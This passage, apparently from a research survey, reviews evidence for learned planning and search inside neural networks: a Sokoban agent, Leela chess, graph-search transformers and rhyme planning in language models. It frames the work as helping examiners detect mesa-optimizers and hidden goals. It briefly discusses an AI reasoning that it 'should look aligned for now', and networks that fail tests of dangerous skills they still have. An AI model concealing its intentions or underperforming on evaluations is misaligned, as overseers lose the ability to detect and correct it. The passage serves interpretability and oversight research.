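Here $r_x$ is the channel's value on square $x$, $f$ keeps values within a fixed range, and $s_x$ is a signal from the board. The weight $a$ extends a route forwards, and $b$ extends it backwards. The real network works on the same principle, but it has several channels per direction and more complicated updates.

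Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 6. The finished route is "push right" on squares 1 to 5. The signal from the board first activates the two ends, squares 1 and 5. One update extends the route to squares 2 and 4, and the next fills square 3 from both sides. Negative signals at the target and at walls stop the route from growing too far. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which produces turns. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

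The same kernels remove dead ends. If square 4 is a wall, the channel gets a negative value there. The extension weights spread this value to square 3 and then to square 2, as they would a positive one, and the route fades from its blocked end. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target reached a junction, continued straight on, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative value spread back to the junction and weakened the first choice there until the alternative replaced it. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall.

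They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, which represent distant moves. It did so in only 48.9% of cases in the short-term channels, which represent the next ten or so moves and where negative values also have other uses. The network needs both sets of channels because boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the later push moves to a short-term channel.

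In the short-term channels, each direction suppresses the others on the same square, so a small advantage quickly grows. In a level with two equally good routes around a corner, both were active at first, and within two moves only one was left. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Other channels pick out the step that starts at the agent's current position and pass it on as the next move.

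This account also explains the zig-zag failure. Routes weaken as they grow, much as a DNC's links blur over many jumps, but the training levels were too small for this to matter. The procedure was general in form, but training had tuned its weights to short routes. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 without retraining, though larger factors could make the activity chaotic.

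### Does this count as search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search. They had found no place where it stores a value for each candidate plan, and the thinking time it needed for a level did not track the effort A* needed. The later analysis, however, found that the network holds several partial routes at once, weakens those that hit obstacles, and keeps the strongest. This meets the definition of search used here, even though the network compares routes locally instead of scoring each complete plan.

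The strongest route is usually the shortest, but not always. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to complete. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses shorter routes because they connect first, and it seems to have no other preference for them, although its training penalised every step.

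Taufeeque and colleagues also present the DRC as the first proven example of an agent that is a mesa-optimizer. This claim is more debatable because Hubinger and colleagues require an objective that is represented inside the system, and the DRC's path channels contain no separate, readable goal. Instead, the strength of a route serves as both the plan and its score. If that counts as an objective, the DRC is a good example of a system whose objective differs from the training reward, though only in a harmless way.

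### How much of the behaviour is explained

Several experiments give an idea of how much of the agent's behaviour this mechanism accounts for, though there is no single figure. One experiment erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. Long-term planning therefore depends mainly, but not entirely, on the path channels.

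The channels also give better control than the probes. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own path, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probes had apparently given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the channels that carry the chosen move worked almost every time, as expected for channels so close to the output.

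The labels are approximate. When the researchers predicted each channel's values from the current board and the agent's future moves, the correlation was about 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for the agent's path. These figures are probably too low, because simple yes-or-no descriptions can't capture a route that is still growing or one that the network later rejects. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 channels.

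They also list behaviour that they can't explain. To save walking, the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, and nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the route it chooses for no apparent reason. An examiner who wanted to prove that the DRC never traps a box would have to account for all of this behaviour.

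Four more networks, trained from different random starts, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The general mechanism therefore does not seem to be an accident of one training run.

### Mazes and dead ends

Other recurrent networks with a grid layout learn to solve mazes, and they can learn to do this by filling in dead ends. The network closes every open square that has only one open neighbour, except for the start and the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. The squares that are still open form the route. The rule uses only a square and its neighbours, so it suits this kind of network, and it works on a maze of any size if the network runs for long enough.

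The rule works only if the maze has no loops. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the rule never closes it, and both ways around the loop remain open. A network that had learned this rule perfectly would pass any test that only made the mazes larger, but fail on a small maze with one loop.

Knutson and colleagues (2024) tested trained networks on altered mazes in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Some of the networks handled larger mazes but failed when the mazes became harder in other ways. Taufeeque and colleagues cite this result to argue that such networks have not learned correct algorithms. A network that fails this way may still have learned a correct algorithm for a narrower problem than the tester had in mind. Inspecting the network's mechanism would show which conditions it relies on, and the tester could then break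 them one by one.

### The board told researchers where to look

Researchers have edited the DRC's plans on hundreds of handmade levels and thousands of ordinary game positions. The DNC studies did not include this kind of test. The DRC's layout mirrors the problem, so each piece of information has a known place, which is much of what an explicit memory was supposed to provide.

But Bush and colleagues still had to decide what to probe for. In Sokoban, they chose single squares because the game's rules are local and the network's state has the shape of the board. The same approach worked less well when they trained a DRC on a version of Pac-Man. Probes for where the agent would go in the rest of the episode found little. After some experimenting, they got clearer results by asking only about the next 16 steps, but they suspected that this merely correlated with what the agent was really representing.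 In that game, the agent seems to plan as far as the next attractive object, whose distance varies.

They also tested another reasonable guess, that the Sokoban agent stores its plan as a list of moves in order. The probes for this received the whole state of a layer and had 64 times as many parameters as those for single squares, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. An examiner who had tested only this guess might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

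## Step six: look for plans in transformer activations

In the DRC, the grid gave researchers a first guess about where to look for a plan. Transformers provide fewer clues, and how many depends on the task. If a small transformer learns to find paths in graphs, its input lists every node and researchers know which algorithms to expect. A chess transformer can have a fixed position for every square of the board, but nobody knows what algorithm it has learned. When a language model writes a poem, there is no board or graph to suggest where to look.

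### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in binary trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the edges, then the goal and the root, and the network outputs the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. These were the same size as the training trees, so the score doesn't measure performance on larger ones.

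The easiest way to solve this task is to climb from the goal, because every node has only one parent. Suppose the edges are r to u, r to v, u to w and w to g. Both u and v look possible from r, but climbing from g leads to w, then u, then r, so the first move must be to u.

The network does much the same. Each layer has an attention head, a component that copies information from one token to another. A token is a unit of input, here usually a node. In the first layer, the head copies the parent in each edge onto the token for the child. Each later head can look up the parent of the node reached so far and copy it to the last token. Five layers remain after the first, so the network can climb at most five edges.

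Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input that should mean the same thing. For example, the third layer should report the node two edges above the goal. They therefore swapped in that layer's output for a different tree with the same node in that place. The score for such a swap is

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

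where the three losses belong to the altered network, a network that guesses at random, and the original. A score of 100% means that the swap did no harm, and the scores were close to 100% for paths of up to five edges.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at once. It stores the resulting pieces of the route at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the last token. A probe read the stored pieces with an F1 score of 92.8%. Replacing them with activity from another tree had almost no effect on paths of up to five edges but a clear effect on longer ones. The network also has a fallback heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own, because a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end.

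Within the five-edge limit, this work reaches the fourth grade of evidence, a known mechanism. But the climbing is not a search as defined here, because a node with one parent has only one route upward. The analysis also covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training data listed them in random order.

### Path merging

Search requires a choice between paths when a node in the graph can have several parents. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without loops. Given a start and a goal, the network has to output the next node on any path between them. A problem's difficulty is measured by its lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

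The training data made a large difference. Most random graphs need only one or two steps of lookahead, and a network trained on them did badly on deeper problems, even at depths that occasionally appeared in its training data. A network trained on an even mix of depths, with graphs designed to make shortcuts fail, was almost perfect. When the training data stopped at 12 steps, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

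Saparov and colleagues use the name "path merging" for the procedure that these networks learned. Each node's token holds a set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges every token's set with another token's set that continues it, all at the same time. On the four-place map, s starts with a and b, and b starts with t, so merging s with b once shows that t is reachable from s. On a long chain, a node's reach can grow from 1 step to 2, then 4, then 8, whereas Bellman-Ford would need eight rounds to reach 8 steps.

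To find the procedure, they changed the attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to find out which node names or positions each important weight depended on, and rebuilt the computation layer by layer. This reconstruction doesn't assume a particular algorithm. They checked only at the end whether an unbroken chain of merges linked every node on the path to the answer. On 2,000 inputs, the method identified path merging in almost all cases for the trained networks but not for an untrained one.

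Many merges joined smaller sets than they could have. The networks had more layers than the training problems required, so training didn't reward the largest possible merges. This would explain why the network trained on 12 steps failed soon after 14. Mohsenvand's 2-SAT network with spare steps failed in a similar way.

Path merging searches all routes at once but records only whether a route exists, so both a and b count as correct next nodes from s, even though the route through a is shorter. To find the shortest route, it would also need to record distances.

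### Larger graphs and larger networks

For eight-layer networks, the share of training runs in which the network learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues then capped the graphs at 31 nodes and made the networks larger. Larger networks got stuck at a mediocre solution sooner but did not reliably need less training to get past it. Letting the network write out its search step by step made the task easier, though larger graphs were still difficult.

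Large graphs are probably a problem because gradient descent rarely finds the procedure when training on them. The procedure itself seems adequate, since eight doublings would in principle cover 256 steps. The experiments used small networks, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones, or training that starts with easy problems, would do better.

Theory also supports this distinction between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two layers are enough for an efficient depth-first search in which the network writes out each move. Each additional layer doubles the distance over which the network can check for reachable nodes before a move. The paper also proves that training finds the two-layer solution, but only with a fixed first layer and a specially symmetric set of training graphs. *Multi-head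 Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer on the tree task, where writing out more steps substitutes for adding layers.

A transformer trained on paths may not merge them. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes transformers that learned to predict shortest paths by comparing distances between learned vectors for the edges. A test for sets of reachable nodes would probably find none in such a transformer, even if it answered correctly.

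### Three lines of evidence in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with an ordinary search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. A bot that uses a slightly smaller network of this kind, without the search program, has reached a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

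They chose positions where look-ahead should matter. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those that Leela solved and a much weaker network did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, because otherwise nobody could predict the move after it. This left about 22,500 puzzles. The sample is useful for detecting look-ahead, but it can't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games.

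Their first test was activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from a run on a slightly different input. For each puzzle, they chose a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that made Leela stop favoring the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.

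Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is Leela's second. The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's landing square and the square they had changed, patching the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

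The second line of evidence is about how this information travels. One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers stopped the heads that matched the third move's piece, such as the rook heads for a rook move, from carrying information out of that move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

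Third, a simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the researchers trained the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. The difference shows that the probe's accuracy depends at least partly on what Leela learned in training. A probe on the weaker network would have been a harder test, since that network also processes chess positions but fails these puzzles.

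In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because Leela sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In puzzles where the moves land on different squares, all the effects were weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 no longer mattered more than the rest of its head. The evidence is therefore strongest for one kind of tactic. It reaches the third grade and includes some pieces of the mechanism. Jenner and colleagues call the behaviour look-ahead rather than search because they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

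### Seven moves ahead, and a second line of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are Leela's third and fourth. The evidence gets weaker with distance, and seven moves seems to be close to the limit of the look-ahead. A probe for the seventh move's landing square had low accuracy, though it beat a probe on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and barely any in others.

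Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 reacted to the same patterns whether they occurred early or late in the sequence, so Leela may reuse one mechanism for several future moves. This head mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more in those that don't.

To test the more important question of whether Leela compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the activations at the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, so both lines affect its decision.

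A search over two candidates would produce this result, but so would separate pattern detectors that scored the two first moves. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. They also don't show whether Leela compares more than two lines, or how it picks the lines to consider.

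### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In some puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in a middle layer, but Leela's final answer was a different move. With filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

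The earlier tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that look-ahead still works in these positions. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The attention weight in layer 12 still had a large effect. In one puzzle, Leela's final probability for the winning move was 5.8%, and removing that single weight reduced it to 1.0%. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer.

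In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer's preferred moves improve the safety of Leela's king and reduce the opponent's threats, among other things. The late layers shifted towards safer moves. They then shifted layer 13's activations in the opposite direction, so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

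That figure may overstate how many puzzles Leela failed because of caution. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover answers Leela had already found. Puzzles reward bold moves, so almost any push towards attack might help. With the change, Leela solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

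Leela's network is trained to match the moves that the full engine prefers after its search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so this caution does not match the training target for those positions. Safe play presumably works well in ordinary games, and Leela carries it over to rare positions where it is wrong.

Inferring behaviour from a mechanism could be a serious mistake here. An examiner who finds the look-ahead and confirms by intervention that it works might predict that Leela will play the sacrifice. That prediction would be wrong in thousands of puzzles, even though the findings were all true. A test of circuit fidelity could reveal the problem, but a probe for future moves could not.

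It's just as risky to infer from behaviour that a mechanism is missing. When Leela declines a mate in two, a modest change to one layer often restores the right move, so the error doesn't show that Leela can't look that far ahead. If other networks work like this, failing a test of some dangerous skill is weak evidence that a network lacks it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about networks that contain a search, but finding one doesn't establish that it controls what the network does.

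### A planned rhyme in a language model

The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model had chosen "rabbit" before it reached the end of the second line.

The researchers replaced parts of the model with a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into features that people can often name. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the interventions. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted features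 for "green", the model often ended the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

The interventions also changed the words in between. "Like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit", and "a powerful" to "habit". This matters because a single future word is closer to a goal than to a plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore require an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning).

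By that standard, the "rabbit" example is good causal evidence of planning. But as Maar and colleagues point out, the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, which outsiders can't examine.

### How common planned rhymes are

Later studies used open models, and at first sight they disagree. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning "universal". They used a simple intervention. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of many lines of each kind and added

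$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

to the activations at one token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme correctly.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, with a clear signal in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of samples, though the estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, the effect was close to zero, which means those models didn't use the rhyme information at the line break even where probes could detect it.

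These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams mostly intervened at different tokens. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, intervening at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, so changing that word's representation is a bit like changing the prompt. A model that attends to the word only when it generates the rhyme would respond in the same way as a model that plans ahead. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning.

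Maar and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on the location. They took the second lines that each model had written, removed the last word of each, and asked the model to complete them without seeing the first line. The model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words did lead towards the rhyme. Under the intervention, they led towards the new one. For example, Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but with "bathed in a golden light" when the intervention pushed it towards a different rhyme.

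Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same effect in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and mostly didn't find it. Their intervention produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models, against a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. They then removed the last word from both the new and the original lines and had the model complete them with the intervention still on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the new lines didn't lead up to it any better than the original ones. But the intervention may have been strong enough to hide a small difference. Maar and colleagues ran their completion test without an intervention.

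### How far ahead, and how many branches

Most clear cases of planning in language models are short. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the word after it, "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and strengthening them fivefold made it more likely in cases they had got wrong. This is both forward and backward planning, but it extends only two words ahead.

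Longer plans were rare. In a few couplets, the larger models had features for a specific word that were active shortly before the word appeared, and these features could make a model write a whole phrase such as "in the night". On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies. These models are all weaker than today's best, and planning increased with model size in these studies, so the negative results may not hold for newer models.

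There is even less evidence about branching. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find paths in graphs that contain two correct routes and one decoy, with no shared nodes. They compressed each model's activations into a few codes and then measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The ratio in the table compares the information that the activations carry about the correct route the model did not choose with the information they carry about the decoy. The researchers trained some models to predict the next token, as is usual, and others to predict several tokens at once.

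| Training | Nodes in route | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens | 4 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6 | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio above 1 means that the model retains more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy. Comparing routes would require this, but the ratio doesn't prove that the model compares them, because path merging, which marks every route that reaches the goal, would produce the same result. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so this is evidence of the second grade.

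They also found that how far ahead the models plan depends on the task. When models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about later choices fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. In the path tasks, it stayed high, and on short routes the models held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The models may work backwards from the goal, as the tree network does.

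### No labels, no list of plans, no proof

An examiner knows which token each transformer activation belongs to, but not what the network stores there. The tree network stored pieces of its route at commas. In Gemma-3-27B, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it stays at the last word. Intervening at the line break, as one would in Gemma, would have had no effect in the other two. A DNC's write weights at least record where the network put each item.

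The successful studies also had a list of plans to test for. The Lichess database gives the best line for each puzzle, and a pronouncing dictionary gives the possible rhymes. No such list exists for a model that writes a long program or pursues a hidden goal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broad action, such as a refusal, and tracing its causes back, but they note that few researchers have tried this. Without a list, an examiner who finds no plan may simply have tested for the wrong kind.

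None of the trained transformers discussed here has been proved correct. The small graph networks couldn't be proved correct in a single pass for graphs of every size. If each merge can at most double a set, six layers can cover at most $2^6 = 64$ nodes on a chain. A proof would have to be limited to graphs up to a certain depth, or include the steps that the network writes out. For Leela, even a proof that the look-ahead is correct would not be enough to prove the output correct, because later layers can override the look-ahead.

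There is still a good case that transformers can be inspected without explicit memory. When researchers changed activations in Leela and several language models, the outputs changed as they had predicted. The DNC studies lack such a test. A transformer can also have ready-made labels, as Leela does with the squares of the chessboard. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would represent a future move on its starting or landing square, because the network's output step reads moves from those squares, and they were largely right.

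But those labels come from the chessboard, and ordinary text has no equivalent labels for the steps of a plan. Even in chess, researchers have only used the labels to find where some future moves are stored. Nobody has yet explained how Leela chooses which lines to examine or how it compares them.

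## Comparing how easily planning is detected in each kind of network

The researchers who studied Leela, the Sokoban agent and the graph networks all had good reason to expect some kind of search or plan. Detection is harder without such a reason, because the examiner has to decide what would count as a plan, what form it might take in the network, and what result would show that there isn't one.

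### Too wide or too narrow a definition

According to NicholasKees and janus, all search algorithms shrink a large space of candidates to one that meets some criterion. Picking one route out of 1,024, for instance, means halving the set ten times. This description is general enough to cover an image classifier, which starts from an enormous range of possible images and ends with a single label, yet few people worry that a classifier is searching.

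Adding detail to the definition of search doesn't help much. Tree search, gradient descent and repeatedly halving an interval have so little in common that a definition covering them all can say little more than "start with some options, keep changing the set, and end with one choice". A thermostat that chooses between "up" and "down" nearly meets that definition. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, notes that a transformer's attention layers may technically meet it too, because they scan many inputs and give more weight to some of them.

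The post argues that looking for a separate search module is a mistake. It predicts that transformers and image networks will contain a messy stack of heuristics mixed with fragments of search, similar to how a chess grandmaster plays with one second per move. Planning would improve gradually from model to model, with no clear warning sign. The post also predicts that networks trained on mazes or chess will not solve them by repeating one procedure.

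Later results on that prediction are mixed. The small transformers that learned path merging count against it, because they repeat much the same step in every layer. The maze networks that fill in dead ends also repeat much the same step, but they are recurrent, and the post says its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. Leela fits the prediction better, since it has attention heads for particular pieces and tactics, and nobody has found a general search routine in it.

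A narrow definition has the opposite problem of missing searches that take an unexpected form. NicholasKees and janus point out that people often search over constraints instead of complete solutions. A chess player may look for threats that every good line has to deal with, and a traveller planning a long trip can settle on going to the airport before choosing a destination. A probe for complete routes would find nothing in a network that searched this way, because it tests the narrower claim that the network stores candidates in a format the probe can read.

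### A choice among scored options

Another approach is to look for a typical trace of planning without defining planning exactly. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the first Sokoban study by Taufeeque and colleagues, describes one such trace in Filan's interview *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*. A network that plans has to represent several possible futures, score each one and act on the best. An examiner who doesn't understand how the network represents the futures or computes the scores might still find where the largest of several numbers determines the action.

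Garriga-Alonso was already unsure about this idea in the interview and expected the same pattern to appear in many places unrelated to planning. Filan objected that a network might also score its options for a trivial, immediate aim, such as waving an arm. Garriga-Alonso replied that networks would probably handle short-term aims with ready-made skills, without explicitly comparing outcomes. But he had also come to doubt that an AI would need much planning to hide its intentions, because the reasoning from "I want X" to "I should look aligned for now" is short.

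Judging by the networks covered so far, this test would produce both false positives and false negatives. Every content lookup in a DNC scores each memory row against a key and favours the best match, so the test would give a false positive at almost every read. It would probably have missed the search in the Sokoban agent, because a route's strength is also its score.

NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a target that can be swapped for another. A general search has to take its target as an input, as A* takes a destination, so a separate part of the network may supply it. If an examiner could find that part and change the target, the network should start working towards the new one. This test might detect a general-purpose planner, but it would miss a network like the Sokoban agent, which always has the same goal and no separate, readable representation of it.

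### Controls against false positives

A probe can give a false positive even when researchers have made a good guess about the form of the plan. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero. The probe may instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which correlates strongly with king safety. Similarly, a probe that predicts a future move may be detecting features of the position that will later lead the network to choose that move, and the network might not have considered it yet.

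Several controls help, but each leaves a gap.

| Control | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on the raw input | The probe solves the problem by itself | The network computes useful features but no plan |
| Same probe on an untrained copy | The architecture alone makes the answer easy to read | Learned features merely correlate with the plan |
| Same probe on an agent that doesn't plan | Ordinary skill at the task explains the result | The agent may plan after all |
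| Intervention on the activations | The network never uses the information | The edit creates a state that never occurs normally |
| Same probe on a toy network with a known plan | The probe is too weak to find any plan | Real networks may store plans differently |

The last control guards against false negatives. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) proposed building toy models that contain a known reward, to check that a probe can find it before trying the probe on realistic networks. His first toy models were very easy to read, and he concluded that they were unrealistic.

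A probe for the wrong kind of plan can also get a weak positive result. Bush and colleagues looked for a list of future moves in the Sokoban agent, and their probes did slightly better than probes on the raw board. They think the probes inferred some of the moves from the arrows that the agent does store. A weak signal may therefore come from a strong plan that the network stores in another form.

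### Predicting the next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) make the most direct comparison of different kinds of agent in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four agents on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. MuZero does this with a fixed tree-search routine, whereas Thinker learns how to use the model. The DRC plans implicitly, in its hidden state. The fourth agent, trained with the standard reinforcement learning method IMPALA, does not plan.

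For each agent, they trained a separate predictor network to forecast the agent's next five actions. Some predictors received only the current board and action. Others also received data from inside the agent: the line of play MuZero's search had visited most, all the lines Thinker had tried, the DRC's hidden states at every tick, or the final convolutional layer of IMPALA's network. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

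After training on 50,000 recorded steps, the predictor for MuZero was right 40% of the time when given only the board and action, and 87% of the time when also given the plan. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would be about 83% without the plan and 97% with it. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal states of the DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately.

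The IMPALA result matters most for detecting planning, because IMPALA's activations improved the forecasts even though it supposedly has no plan. Better forecasts from an agent's activations are therefore not evidence that it plans. Chung and colleagues point out that the activations may be easier to learn from than the raw board.

However, IMPALA may not be a true non-planning control. Chung et al. classify it as non-planning because it has no model of the game and no search routine, and because agents of this type usually do badly on tasks that need planning. But Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both found plans in ResNets trained on Sokoban, and these, like the IMPALA agent, are convolutional networks with residual blocks and no recurrence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a plan. Linear probes for each square, like those used on the DRC, could test this.

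The test may also understate how much of a plan the DRC has. It requires predicting the next five actions in order, but the DRC stores directions on squares, which don't fix the order. MuZero's plan is already a list of actions, so the predictor has little to convert.

In a second task, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue and used the predictors to forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The plans of MuZero and Thinker improved these forecasts considerably, while the internal states of the DRC and IMPALA didn't help. The colour doesn't affect the reward, so the DRC and IMPALA didn't need to track it. MuZero and Thinker had an unusual advantage because Chung and colleagues had trained the model of the game to reproduce the whole board, including the blue square. This difference probably reflects what the agents had to represent more than it reflects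 explicit planning.

Chung and colleagues also tried making predictions without looking inside the agent. They let the DRC and IMPALA play five steps in a learned model of the game and gave the predictor the result. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the model was almost exact. They then made the model worse in three ways: by shrinking it, by replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, and by displaying the player up to one step away from its true position. Forecasts of actions generally suffered less when they relied on plans than on simulation. For forecasts about the blue square, neither method was consistently less affected.

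Simulation works equally well on agents that plan and agents that don't, so it can't detect planning. It may still be enough for someone who only wants to know what an agent is about to do.

### MuZero's tree of imagined states

MuZero might seem to leave nothing to detect, because its designers wrote the search. Every candidate line is in the tree, along with a count of how often the search visited it. The difficulty is in knowing what the candidates mean. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build the tree from three learned functions:

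$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observed board $o$ into a hidden state $s^0$. For each imagined move $a^k$, the function $g$ produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward $r^k$. The function $f$ suggests further moves, $p^k$, and estimates the value $v^k$ of the position. Training only requires the rewards, suggested moves and values to be accurate, so $s^k$ need not match the real board after $k$ moves, or even contain enough information to reconstruct it.

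The moves along each branch keep their ordinary names, which is probably a large part of why MuZero's plan predicts its actions so well. The states between the moves have no such names. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games, each time adding a decoder to rebuild the board or screen from the hidden state. The decoder made little overall difference to how well MuZero played.

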